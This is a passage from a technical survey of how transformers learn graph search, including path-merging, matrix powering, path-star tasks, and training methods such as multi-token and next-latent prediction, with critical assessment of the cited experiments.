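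They compared three ways of generating training graphs. In the "naïve" distribution, the vertices are arranged in a row and each receives one to four parents at random from those to its left. Most lookaheads are then 1 or 2, and lookaheads above 6 are extremely rare even with 41 vertices. In the "star" distribution, several arms of equal length extend from the start, and the goal is at the end of one of them.

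For the "balanced" distribution, they pick the lookahead first, so that all lookahead values are equally common. They draw a chain of that length from start to goal and add other arms at least as long. This graph would still allow shortcuts, because the start would have no parent and every other vertex would have exactly one. They therefore add a chain that leads into the start, and more vertices with up to three parents and three children each.

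The network trained on these graphs has 6 layers with one head each, and every position can attend to the whole prompt. Training used 883 million examples and never repeated a batch. When trained on naïve graphs, the network did badly at a lookahead of 5. When trained on star graphs, it did reasonably well on balanced graphs but less well on naïve ones. Only training on balanced graphs gave near-perfect results on all three types. Training on lookaheads up to 12 generalized to 13 and 14 but no further.

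### Reconstructing the computation from attention

Saparov and colleagues developed a method that does not require guessing the algorithm in advance. For each prompt, they work backwards from the answer. They change each attention weight at the last position of the last layer, first to zero and then to the largest weight in its row, and mark it as important if the score of the network's answer drops by more than a threshold. They test the large value because some heads identify a token by giving it an unusually low weight. In earlier layers, they look for weights that affect either the answer or the weights already marked. A network with 6 layers and 128 positions has 98,304 weights to test per prompt, so the method is only practical for small networks.

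They then find out what each link depends on. They replace one vertex number in the prompt with an unused one, or erase the information about one position, and check whether the query and key still match as well. If replacing vertex 6 weakens the match, the link must rely on information about vertex 6. Finally, they put the links together from the first layer upwards, keeping a link only if earlier links could have delivered the information it relies on and it contributes to the answer.

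This procedure led them to an algorithm they call path-merging, in which each vertex stores a set of vertices and enlarges it by reading the set of another vertex. To see how it works, suppose that two arms leave vertex 0:

```
0 → 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 6 → 7 → 8
0 → 11 → 12 → 13 → 14 → 15 → 16 → 17 → 18
```

The goal is 8. In the backward version of the algorithm, each vertex stores the vertices from which a path leads to it.

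| Layer | Vertex 8 reads from | Set at vertex 8 afterwards | Edges covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7, 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 6, 7, 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 to 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 to 8 | 8 |

In the first layer, the network adds only the other end of vertex 8's own edge to vertex 8's set. By the second, vertex 7's set includes 6, which the network can copy to vertex 8. In the third layer, it copies the set of vertex 6, which now goes back to 4, and in the fourth it copies the set of vertex 4, which goes back to the start. The network still has to pick the neighbour of the start that is in the set of the goal, vertex 8. This is 1, because 11 does not lead to 8.

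All the other vertices go through the same steps at the same time, so vertex 18 also ends up with a complete set, though this question doesn't require it. This is the doubling method from the section on depth, except that each position holds a set instead of a single pointer. With $k$ layers, it covers up to $2^{k-1}$ edges, so 6 layers can cover 32.

Saparov and colleagues analysed 2,000 prompts. They counted the algorithm as present if, for every vertex on the path to the goal, an unbroken series of merges carried that vertex from the first layer to the last position. They found the algorithm in almost all the examples for the trained networks, but not in an untrained network of the same design.

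In the network trained on lookaheads up to 20, vertices on the path mostly read from a vertex one step back in layers 1 and 2, two steps back in layer 3 and four steps back in layer 4, as in the table. The pattern was less regular in the network trained on lookaheads up to 12, where two layers seemed to search backwards from the goal and two forwards from the start. Saparov and colleagues suspect that the direction depends on the random starting weights.

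Many merges also fall short of the maximum. In the third layer, for example, vertex 8 might read from a copy of vertex 6 whose set only goes back to vertex 5. Training doesn't penalize this, because the network has more layers than it needs for the lookaheads in its training data. Saparov and colleagues use this to explain why the network trained on lookaheads up to 12 fails beyond 14, although six layers of perfect merges would reach much farther.

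The evidence for the individual links comes from interventions in which Saparov and colleagues changed attention weights and inputs and measured the effects. Their conclusion that the links together perform path-merging is partly interpretation, because they discard links that fit neither a merge nor a copy from a vertex connected to the start or the goal. An unbroken series of merges also does not show that the answer depends only on those merges, and they acknowledge that the network may use other algorithms or heuristics at the same time. Swapping the stored sets between graphs, as Brinkmann and colleagues did with the outputs of their heads, would be a more direct test.

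If the account is right, path-merging is search in the full sense described in the first section, because the network computes where the edges of a new graph lead, including edges on the wrong arm, and uses the result to choose a step.

### Larger graphs and larger networks

Saparov and colleagues trained 8-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each maximum graph size. As the graphs grew, fewer runs reached 99.5% accuracy on the training distribution within 236 million examples, and eventually almost none did. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) puts the share of successful runs below 20% for graphs with more than 40 vertices. A shortage of layers cannot explain the failures, because 8 layers of merges could cover 128 edges.

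Next, the researchers limited the graphs to 31 vertices and made the networks larger, mainly by widening the vectors. Larger networks reached a plateau at a loss of about 1 sooner, but the time from there to a full solution had no visible relation to size. Results were similar for networks in which each position reads only earlier ones, with the kind of position encoding common in language models, and when the prompt expressed each edge as a sentence such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus".

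Saparov and colleagues then let the networks write out the search in two formats. In the first, the network receives the graph and the vertices that a depth-first search has visited so far, and predicts the next one. Three layers were enough to learn this at every graph size they tried, but the task was harder to learn on larger graphs. On graphs of up to 35 vertices, larger networks learned from fewer examples but needed more computation overall. Inserting blank tokens at random between the visited vertices helped a network learn to backtrack over longer distances, but did not help it handle larger graphs.

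The second format divides each step into two. The network first selects a visited vertex that still has an unvisited child, and then names such a child. On large graphs, networks did well on the first part but poorly on the second, even though finding a child of a given vertex is a simple look-up in the edge list. Even when Ma and Sojoudi trained only the second layer of their two-layer network, cases where the current vertex has both an unvisited child and an edge back to the vertex the search came from took about 500 times as long to learn as the rest. That edge gives the earlier vertex extra weight in the part of the network that should identify new vertices.

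Saparov and colleagues conclude that future transformers "will not solve the search task with standard training". Their networks did learn less reliably as the graphs grew, even with unlimited training data designed to make shortcuts useless. But the networks were tiny compared with language models, and the test of network size used graphs of at most 31 vertices and only four random initializations per size. That test also mostly varied width, which earlier sections showed to be a poor substitute for depth in tasks of this kind.

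The networks in the test of graph size also had short training runs, with just over a quarter as many examples as the successful 6-layer network. They had about the same number of weight updates, but their batches were a quarter the size. These networks had to learn long lookaheads from the start, whereas in Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments on composing permutations, training worked only when it began with short sequences. Saparov and colleagues suggest trying such a curriculum, and they accept that much larger models might learn to search.

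The task itself may be part of the difficulty. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* notes that balanced graphs are closely related to path-star graphs, which are hard to learn from the answer alone for reasons given in the next section. The experiments therefore support only the narrower conclusion that widening a small network does not make this training method reliable. They provide little evidence about language models with many more layers and different training.

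### Tripling the reach of each layer

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain one way training data can determine whether a network learns an algorithm or a shortcut. The network receives an undirected graph and has to decide for every pair of vertices whether a path connects them. Each position represents one vertex and receives that vertex's row of the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each neighbour and for the vertex itself.

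The proofs use a simplified "disentangled" transformer. It has attention layers but no feedforward layers, and each layer appends its result to the vectors instead of adding it to them. This keeps the results of different layers separate, but doubles the length of the vectors with each layer. For a graph with 20 vertices, each vector has 160 numbers after two layers.

Each layer of this network can triple the distance covered by a vertex's list. Suppose that each vertex in a chain numbered 0 to 9 starts with a list of itself and its direct neighbours. The list of vertex 0 contains 0 and 1, and the list of vertex 2 contains 1, 2 and 3. Because both lists contain 1, vertex 0 attends to vertex 2 and copies its list. After this layer, the list of vertex 0 contains 0 to 3, and the list of vertex 6 contains 3 to 9. Both lists now contain 3, so in the next layer vertex 0 can copy the list of vertex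 6 and reach 9. In general, if all lists extend $r$ edges, two lists can overlap when their vertices are up to $2r$ edges apart, and the copied list extends another $r$ edges, for a total of $3r$.

The same steps appear in the equation for a layer,

$$\mathrm{Attn}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(hWh^{\top})\,h,$$

where $h$ holds the vectors of all $n$ positions, $W$ is the layer's weight matrix, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The network starts with $h = [I, A]$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $A$ the adjacency matrix. If $W$ is also an identity matrix, then $hh^{\top} = I + A^2$, so positions up to two edges apart attend to each other. Multiplying by $h$ gives $[I + A^2,\ A + A^3]$. The entries of $A^3$ count the routes of up to three edges between two vertices, because each vertex counts as its own neighbour and a route can stay in place. The next layer reaches $A^9$.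 Ye and colleagues call this method matrix powering.

| Layers | Backward chaining | Path-merging | Matrix powering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 27 |
| 6 | 5 | 32 | 729 |

The table gives the number of edges each method can cover, excluding register tokens. Matrix powering has an advantage because its prompt gives each position a complete list of neighbours. With an edge list, the network has to use its first layer to connect the two ends of each edge.

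Ye and colleagues prove that $L$ layers can solve every graph with a diameter of at most $3^L$. They also prove that this limit is exact for networks without negative weights if the graphs have enough vertices. For example, every two-layer network without negative weights fails on some 23-vertex graph with a diameter of 10.

The proof has two cases. In the first, some layer gives a positive score to two vertices that no path connects. Later layers cannot cancel this score because they have no negative weights. Ye and colleagues then construct a graph that preserves the mistake and also contains a path of $3^L + 1$ edges. In the second case, no layer makes this mistake. Ye and colleagues show that the distance information travels can then at most triple per layer, so the network misses pairs that are $3^L + 1$ edges apart.

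The two-layer networks described in the previous section can exceed this limit, because they can solve any graph problem if their vectors are wide enough and their feedforward parts powerful enough. But trained networks stopped at the predicted distance, even without restrictions on their weights. Disentangled networks with two layers were at least 99% accurate for pairs up to 9 edges apart and unreliable beyond that. With three layers, the limit was 27 edges. An ordinary two-layer transformer also stopped at 9.

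### Which training graphs lead to the algorithm

Ye and colleagues trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on random graphs with 20 vertices, and its answers on new random graphs were almost perfect. On graphs made of two separate chains of ten vertices, it almost never got all the pairs right, even though two layers should be enough for these chains, where the longest distance is 9.

If a network treats all vertices alike, regardless of how they are numbered, each weight matrix of the disentangled transformer splits into two parts. One combines information only between vertices whose lists overlap, which is matrix powering. The other counts each vertex's neighbours, ignoring which vertices they are, and predicts that two vertices are connected if both have many neighbours. This prediction is often right in random graphs. But in a graph made of two separate groups of ten, with every vertex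 joined to all others in its group, it wrongly predicts that the two groups are connected.

Early in training, both parts grow because both help with easy pairs. Their later growth depends on the data. If two connected vertices are more than $3^L$ edges apart, matrix powering cannot recognise the connection, so the network can only reduce its error by relying more on the neighbour count. Disconnected graphs reduce this reliance, because the neighbour count predicts connections that do not exist. Ye and colleagues prove that graphs within the limit favour matrix powering, while a large enough share of connected graphs beyond it favours the neighbour count.

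When graphs with diameters beyond the limit were removed from the training data, matrix powering came to account for nearly all of the weights in a one-layer disentangled network. The ordinary two-layer transformer, trained only on graphs with a diameter of at most 9, generalised to the two chains and to the two separate groups. Keeping a small share of graphs beyond the limit in the training data did no harm.

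Training only on very easy graphs did not work either. One layer can cover three edges, and the network trained on graphs with diameters up to 3 did best. A network trained on diameters up to 2 solved only the shorter test chains, and one trained on diameters up to 4 had trouble with all of them. These results also help explain those of Saparov and colleagues. Their naïve graphs contained too few long lookaheads, whereas the random graphs here contained too many long distances for the network's depth. But this does not explain why their 8-layer networks failed on larger balanced graphs, because those networks had more layers than they needed.

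Ye and colleagues read the algorithm from the disentangled network's weights and changed the training data to show what makes it appear. They did not patch activations. For ordinary transformers, the evidence is the distance limit and the success on unfamiliar graphs, so these models may have learned a different algorithm with a similar limit. Matrix powering is search because it finds which vertices can be reached from each vertex, but it involves no planning because the network does not choose a step.

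### Shortest paths without following edges

A two-layer transformer that reads an edge list could cover only two edges by path-merging. Yet in *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer networks to write shortest paths of up to nine edges, one vertex at a time. The graphs were undirected and connected, with 3 to 10 vertices. After training on about a million examples, the network was right 99.42% of the time on graphs that did not appear in training. One-layer networks did not learn the task.

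In the second layer, some heads attend to the edges at the current vertex and others to the edges at the goal. They read these edges from a marker token that follows each edge in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues therefore examined the vectors the first layer produces at these markers and found that edges close to each other in the graph have similar vectors.

They compared these vectors with a standard way of drawing a map of a graph. It starts from the line graph, which has one vertex for each edge of the original graph and joins two of them if the edges share an endpoint. The chain a–b–c–d has three edges, for instance, so its line graph is a chain of three vertices. The method then computes the normalised Laplacian,

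$$\bar{L} = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2},$$

where $A$ is now the adjacency matrix of the line graph and $D$ lists how many neighbours each of its vertices has. The eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues give each edge a few coordinates, which tend to be similar for edges that are close together. In a network with four heads, distances on this map had a correlation of 0.92 with distances between the network's vectors. To compute the latter, Cohen and colleagues first reduced the vectors to their four main directions of variation.

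From this, they derived an algorithm called Spectral Line Navigation. It places all the edges on the map, measures the straight-line distance from each edge at the current vertex to each edge at the goal, and follows the edge with the smallest distance. It then repeats from the next vertex. The algorithm finds a shortest path in 99.32% of the test cases, very close to the network's own score.

That agreement is weak evidence that the network uses the algorithm, because any method that nearly always finds a shortest path, including ordinary breadth-first search, would agree equally well. The number of eigenvectors the algorithm uses is also adjustable. One was enough for about 80% of the graphs, and Cohen and colleagues used more for the others. They seem to have chosen the number according to what worked for each graph, which would inflate the score. Checking whether the algorithm and the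 network fail on the same graphs would be more informative.

The correlation could also have a simpler cause. Suppose that each marker only stored the sum of the vectors for its edge's two endpoints, and that the vectors for different vertices were perpendicular and of length 1. The inner product of two edges would then be the number of endpoints they share, so the matrix of all inner products would be

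$$2I + A,$$

with $A$ again the adjacency matrix of the line graph. Reducing such vectors to their main directions of variation would bring out coordinates closely related to those on the map, even if the network had not computed any distances. A comparison with these simple sums would show how much of the correlation remains to be explained.

Cohen and colleagues also predicted that a network would need vectors with more than 45 numbers to represent the Laplacian of a 10-vertex graph, because such a graph can have up to 45 edges. Networks with vectors of 64 or more numbers did learn the task, while one with vectors of 32 numbers failed. That smaller network succeeded when they limited the graphs to 15 or 25 edges, but not when the limit was 35. These results fit their account, but a network that stored the edges as a plain list would also need more room for graphs with more edges.

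The evidence for Spectral Line Navigation is correlational. Even if the network does use it, the algorithm is not search in the sense of the first section, because it does not compute where a step leads. At each step, it picks the available edge whose vector is closest to those of the goal's edges. This is a heuristic, though a well-informed one, since the vectors depend on the whole graph. Researchers could test whether the network uses the algorithm by shifting an edge's vector towards those of the goal's edges and checking whether the network then picks that edge.

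## Learning to find a path from the answer alone

Most of the networks in the previous section trained on graphs with many different lookaheads, so they could learn short searches before long ones. Learning is much harder when every training graph needs the same lookahead and only the final answer provides feedback. Researchers study this case with path-star graphs, in which several equally long arms leave the start and the goal lies at the end of one of them. Here is one with two arms:

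```
4 → 7 → 1 → 6 → 3
4 → 2 → 5 → 8 → 9
```

The start is 4 and the goal is 9, so the correct first step is 2. A model can't work this out from the graph near the start, because both neighbours have one outgoing edge, both arms have four vertices, and the vertex numbers and the order of the edge list are random. Swapping 3 and 9 makes 7 the correct first step, although nothing within three steps of the start changes. A model that cannot connect the goal to the start has to guess, and with $d$ arms it is right with probability $1/d$.

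The route back from the goal never branches, as in the trees that Brinkmann and colleagues used, so a solver can work backwards from 9 through 8 and 5 to 2 without making any choices.

### How correct prefixes hide the first step

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) trained models to write out the whole path from start to goal. Language models usually learn by teacher forcing. At each position in an answer, the model receives the correct tokens so far, regardless of what it would have written, and learns to predict the next one. The path in the example gives the model four predictions to learn.

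| Correct path so far | Next vertex | What the model needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | Connect the goal to one of the start's neighbours |
| 4, 2 | 5 | Look up the edge that leaves 2 |
| 4, 2, 5 | 8 | Look up the edge that leaves 5 |
| 4, 2, 5, 8 | 9 | Look up the edge that leaves 8 |

Three of the four predictions need only a look-up. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. A model learns the look-ups quickly, and after that it can learn to trace an arm only from predicting the first step.

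That step gives very little guidance. Suppose that tracing an arm takes four look-ups in a row, and that the network could learn each in ten ways, only one of which is right. There are 10,000 combinations, and one with three correct look-ups does no better than one with none. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that if partly correct combinations give no signal, the time needed to learn the first step grows exponentially with the number of look-ups.

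In the path-star task, the model has never learned which first step is right. This problem differs from the better-known one of errors accumulating in long answers. A model that gets each token wrong 1% of the time has an 87% chance of making at least one error in a 200-token answer, but a program that checks the answer and backtracks could often repair it.

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested a small transformer, a recurrent Mamba model, and GPT-2 Large, which was pretrained on ordinary text. They trained each model on 200,000 graphs of the same shape. The models fitted the training data perfectly but were right only about one time in $d$ on new graphs of that shape. They had learned the shortcut and were guessing the first step. When given a random neighbour of the start as the first step, nearly all of them followed that arm to its end, whether or not the goal was there.

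As a remedy, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the correct earlier tokens with identical placeholders, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph and the question. For most graph shapes, the models could no longer fit even the training data, but on some easier shapes they learned to solve new graphs. In GPT-2 Large, accuracy rose first for the later vertices, which suggests that the model learned the path backwards from the goal.

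Models did much better when trained to write the path from goal to start, even when trained from scratch. Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that the architectures can express and learn the backward solution. But a model that writes the path backwards makes each look-up in a separate pass, so this result does not show that it could make them all in a single pass.

### Small changes that make the task learnable

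In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Arvid Frydenlund shows that the failure depends on details of the training. He trained 8-layer transformers on 100 million examples, generating new graphs throughout. With standard training they failed even on graphs of nine vertices, the size of the example above. Each of the following changes made the task learnable on small graphs:

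- hiding some of the correct earlier tokens
- training the model at every step to rank the remaining vertices of the path in order, above all other vertices
- training on trees that branch along the way to the goal, then testing on path-star graphs
- mixing arms of different lengths in the training data
- naming a random vertex on the correct arm in the question, instead of the one at its end

Mixing lengths and naming a random vertex leave the shortcut in place, because the model still receives the correct earlier tokens. The shortcut therefore cannot be the whole reason for the failure. Frydenlund argues that all of these changes work by giving the model easier versions of the same problem. If the question names 5 instead of 9, the model has to go back only one edge to find 2. If it names 8, the model has to go back two edges, and it can build on what it has already learned.

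*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) removed the shortcut by using binary trees, in which the path branches at every vertex before the goal. With ordinary training, accuracy had stayed at 50% on two-armed stars however much data they used, but on the trees it improved with more data and larger models. Huang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the missing shortcut. Frydenlund's explanation fits equally well, because the second choice in a tree needs one less step of lookahead than the first.

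Another experiment separates following an arm from choosing one. Frydenlund had models write a list before the path, pairing the first vertex of each arm with its last. The models learned which vertices come first, which come last, and how to sort one of the two sets, but they usually could not match the first vertices to the last ones. Only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. Since making the list requires no choice between arms, Frydenlund concludes that the difficulty is following an arm internally, not planning.

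The order of the edges also matters. The task became learnable when each arm's edges appeared in path order, interleaved with edges from other arms. With a fully shuffled list, the model needs different rules for joining two edges depending on which comes first, because each position can attend only to earlier ones.

Frydenlund does not explain why easier versions are necessary. One possibility is a link to parity, the problem of telling whether the number of 1s in a string is odd. An earlier section turned parity into a graph with two rows, and Frydenlund cites a similar construction that turns it into a path-star task. Transformers are known to have great difficulty learning parity, which depends on every bit, but Frydenlund found little support for such sensitivity as the cause of the failure here.

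All of his methods stopped working as the arms became longer or more numerous. He advises against using the path-star task as a stand-in for search in general, and thinks its difficulties are unlikely to carry over fully to more complex tasks. Bachmann and Nagarajan had conjectured, without testing it, that the difficulties would carry over to tasks such as story-writing, where a writer may need to decide on a backstory before writing a conflict that appears earlier in the text.

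### Training at a single lookahead

Xu and colleagues trained their models to output only the first vertex after the start. This removed the later steps, which were easy look-ups that could have dominated the training signal. In each run, all graphs had the same number of arms and the same arm length, so a model that learned to handle arms of five vertices did so without training on shorter ones.

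They began with arms of three vertices and added one whenever a model succeeded, starting each time from the original model and not from the one that had just learned the shorter task. At each length they tried 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 arms. To compare results across different numbers of arms $k$, they converted accuracy into a skill score:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Skill rescales accuracy so that guessing among the start's neighbours scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. An accuracy of 70% is a skill of 0.4 with two arms and 0.67 with ten. A model passes at a given length if, for at least one number of arms, the chance that guessing would do as well is at most 1 in 100,000.

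| Model | Training examples | Longest arms passed | Numbers of arms passed at that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 100,000 | 3 | 4 of 5 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | 4 | 4 of 5 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 4 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted only | 3 in each prompt | 7 | at least 1 of 5 |

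The small transformer from the first section was trained from scratch. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen models and GPT-4o, which were already pretrained on large amounts of text, on the graphs. They could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, so they gave it three solved examples in each prompt and switched off its hidden reasoning.

Frydenlund's shortest arms had four vertices after the start, and the small transformer also failed at that length. Its success with three vertices therefore does not contradict the earlier failures.

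The models learned in two stages. They first learned to name some neighbour of the start, which brought their accuracy to $1/k$. Accuracy then either jumped to nearly 100% or stayed at $1/k$. A sudden jump would be expected if partly correct methods bring no improvement. When accuracy stayed at $1/k$, the small transformer went on to memorise its training graphs. With ten arms, the small transformer did not even complete the first stage, while the larger models always did. Scale therefore helped more with the number of arms than with their length.

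The table can't be used to compare model sizes cleanly, because the amount of training data varies by a factor of 1,000. Chance also seems to have affected the results. Qwen 3-32B learned arms of five vertices when there were four or five arms, but not when there were two or three. GPT-4o learned them with two, three, five and ten arms, but not with four. Nothing about the task explains these gaps, so repeating the runs with different random seeds might raise some of the limits. Xu and colleagues doubt that more data would raise them, because accuracy drops so abruptly from near-perfect to guessing, but they don't rule it out.

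Some models could handle longer arms than they could learn from directly. Training on arms of six, seven or eight vertices never brought a model above chance, but Qwen 3-32B, trained only on arms of five vertices, did better than chance on arms of up to eight. Xu and colleagues give eight as the overall limit for the best models, although in one passage they write that GPT-4o reached four vertices beyond its training length, which would be nine.

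On these longer arms, several models scored below chance because they often named a vertex on the correct arm but not next to the start. For Qwen 2.5-7B, such answers made up 95% of the errors. If a model traces back from 9 in the example and stops too early, it answers 5 instead of 2. Xu and colleagues interpret these errors as finding the right arm but failing to complete the steps. But a model that traces back from the goal is on the right arm wherever it stops, so the errors are evidence of backward tracing and do not show that the model had connected the arm to the start.

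### Enough layers but too little signal

A lack of layers cannot explain why the small transformer stopped at three. The backward chaining described in the previous section follows one edge in every layer after the first, so an arm of four vertices needs five layers. The network has eight, enough for arms of seven vertices even at this slow rate, and doubling would take it much further. (The edges in this version have no direction, so the network must also avoid going back the way it came.)

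Xu and colleagues also trained versions with 16 and 32 layers, enough for 15 and 31 single steps, but these models still failed on arms of four vertices. Wider vectors and more attention heads did not help, and sometimes worsened results on arms of three vertices.

More direct evidence comes from distilling written steps into hidden ones. Xu and colleagues first trained the 8-layer network to write the path backwards, then removed the written vertices one at a time from the front:

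```
9 8 5 2
8 5 2
5 2
2
```

At the end, the network had to give the first step immediately. With two arms, it succeeded at every length up to six vertices, while direct training had failed at four. This shows that an 8-layer network of this size can solve the task at these lengths, even though direct training did not find the weights to do so. With three or more arms, the distilled network still succeeded only at a length of three, and with two arms of seven vertices its accuracy was zero. Xu and colleagues attribute these failures to the network's limited capacity.

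In the final test, models could also write out the backward path. The Qwen models learned this within about 20 training updates and were almost perfect even on arms of 20 vertices. The small transformer also improved greatly but failed on some graphs with many arms. The training supervised every step, and each step had its own forward pass. The prompt for the large models also described the backtracking method. This control shows that each look-up is easy, but it cannot separate the difficulty of learning the steps from that of doing them all in one pass. The distilled network and the success on untrained lengths are better evidence on this question, and both suggest that learning was the main obstacle at the lengths where direct training first failed.

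Saparov and colleagues trained small networks on a mixture of lookaheads, and these networks handled lookaheads much longer than three steps. The limits in the table therefore apply to learning from one fixed lookahead, not to transformers in general.

### What the limits say about larger models

Xu and colleagues argue that scale helps little with this kind of planning, since going from the small transformer to GPT-4o added only two steps. Their results for GPT-5.4 are less clear. Without solved examples in the prompt, it passed at five vertices, one more than GPT-4o. With three examples, it passed at seven, while GPT-4o passed only at four. The two model versions date from August 2024 and March 2026, so the limit with examples rose by three steps in 19 months.

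GPT-5.4 passed on arms of seven vertices, but its skill had already declined on shorter arms. With examples in the prompt, its skill was at least 0.98 on arms of up to four vertices, 0.70 to 0.92 on arms of five, and 0.36 to 0.76 on arms of six. Models trained on the task were usually either near perfect or at chance, so their limit of five describes a more reliable ability than GPT-5.4's limit of seven.

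The criterion is lenient because weak performance with a single number of arms is enough to pass, but it can also miss real ability. Xu and colleagues tested the GPT models on only 100 graphs per setting. With two arms, a model needed 72 correct answers to pass, or a skill of 0.44. GPT-5.4 failed at six vertices without examples, but its score with ten arms corresponds to 25 correct answers, one short of passing. Its skill was above zero for all five numbers of arms, which makes pure guessing very unlikely.

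Xu and colleagues use prompting with examples as a proxy for what further training would achieve. In the four models they tested both ways, training raised the limit by at most one vertex. If GPT-5.4 followed this pattern, it would reach seven or eight, but four models are a small basis for an estimate. Each training run also used a single length, so the comparison does not show what GPT-5.4 could learn from mixed lengths. There appears to be no published replication, and no test of models released since March 2026.

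The choice of graph also matters. Xu and colleagues describe star graphs as a lower bound on difficulty because they are the cleanest case, with no misleading local cues. But if Frydenlund is right, their symmetry makes them unusually hard to learn, because no intermediate step gives the model an easier version of the problem. Ordinary training text presumably contains problems of many lengths, often with intermediate steps. The experiments show that a model may fail to learn a long internal computation from its result alone. They are weaker evidence about the length of the computations that language models may have learned from richer data.

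### Training models to predict further ahead

The limit also depends on what a model learns to predict. Huang and colleagues added output heads that predict tokens beyond the next one. All heads share the same layers, and the model uses only the next-token head when it writes its answer. With 500,000 training examples, predicting one additional token raised accuracy from 50% to 100% on stars with two arms of four vertices.

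They explain how this works in a two-layer network, using graphs like this one:

```
3 → 7 → 2
3 → 6 → 0
```

The path from the start, 3, to the goal, 0, is 3, 6, 0. When the network has to predict 6, the additional head must predict 0, which it can copy from the question. In the simplified network, this head reads directly from the first layer, so training it teaches the first layer to attend to the goal. The second layer can then look up the edge that ends at 0 and find 6. With ordinary training, neither layer gets a useful signal until the other works.

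The proof covers only this case, where the first step is next to the goal and one look-up is enough. Xu and colleagues excluded such graphs because copying solves them. However, Huang and colleagues found similar attention patterns in a standard 8-layer transformer on star graphs with five longer arms. Predicting seven tokens also raised accuracy from 10% to 87% on finding values that make a logical formula true.

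*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) trains the model to predict its own internal state instead. A small additional network receives the model's final vector at one position and the next token, predicts the final vector at the next position, and repeats this for several steps. The small network has no access to the prompt, so it cannot look up edges. To predict what follows 2 in the example at the start of this section, it needs a vector at 4 that already contains information about the rest of the arm. The small network is removed after training, so the method adds no computation when the model answers.

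Teoh and colleagues used 200,000 training examples, as Bachmann and Nagarajan did. Their models solved nearly all new graphs in each of three shapes: two arms of nine vertices, five arms of four, and seven arms of six. Nine vertices is well beyond what Xu and colleagues' models could learn directly, even though all graphs of a given shape had the same length. But Teoh and colleagues' models also received more information, because the additional objective used the correct path at every step.

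It is unclear how much these methods help ordinary language models. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. The best version with next-latent prediction averaged 59.2% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.8% for ordinary training. That gain is much smaller than the one on path-star graphs, perhaps because these benchmarks rarely require looking far ahead.

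In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) give the model more computation before it answers. Their method, latent lookahead, feeds the model's final vectors back in as new inputs for several steps, much like the continuous thoughts in an earlier section. They train each vector to predict one of the next tokens. The vectors can also attend to each other in both directions, so later predictions can correct earlier ones.

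| Task | Ordinary training | Blank tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| Which of two vertices is reachable | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

These results are for a two-layer model, and they do not show what one forward pass can do, since the feedback adds serial steps. They are further evidence that more layers are not enough. An ordinary 32-layer transformer solved 80% of the small Sudokus, hardly more than an ordinary two-layer one. A two-layer model that ran 15 rounds of latent lookahead, with a similar amount of computation to the 32-layer model, solved 89%. When Noci and colleagues added the method to small language models already trained on text, the results on mathematics and logic were mixed, and the models seemed to have trouble learning to look ahead.

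### Graphs stored in the weights

In all the path-star experiments so far, each prompt contains a new graph. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a transformer to memorise one large, fixed path-star graph. Some training examples give a vertex and ask for one of its neighbours. Others give the vertex at the end of an arm and ask for the whole path from the start. The test uses arms for which the model has seen every edge but never the complete path.

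The prompt names only the goal, so the model has to recall the graph from its weights. The transformer learned to find paths even in very large graphs, although it must still output the start node and then the correct neighbour, which should be as hard as before. Models that receive the graph in the prompt fail even on small graphs. Mamba models also succeeded when they had to recall the graph from their weights.

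Noroozizadeh and colleagues explain this by comparing two ways of storing edges. In an associative memory, each vertex $u$ has an essentially arbitrary vector $\Phi(u)$, and a separate matrix $W$ records which pairs are neighbours. In a geometric memory, the vectors themselves contain this information:

$$\text{associative: } \Phi(u)^{\top} W\, \Phi(v) \qquad\qquad \text{geometric: } \Phi(u)^{\top}\Phi(v)$$

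With an associative memory, finding the first step on an arm of $\ell$ vertices takes a chain of look-ups, and learning it would be the same all-or-nothing problem as before. With a geometric memory, vertices that are close in the graph have similar vectors, even if they never appeared together in training. The model can then replace the chain of look-ups with a single comparison, picking the neighbour of the start whose vector is most similar to the goal's.

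Some linear algebra shows how vectors that only have to represent edges can also reflect longer distances. The adjacency matrix $A$ of an undirected graph is a weighted sum of patterns, one for each eigenvector $x_i$, and the matrix that counts routes of $\ell$ edges is built from the same patterns:

$$A = \sum_i \lambda_i\, x_i x_i^{\top} \qquad\qquad A^{\ell} = \sum_i \lambda_i^{\ell}\, x_i x_i^{\top}$$

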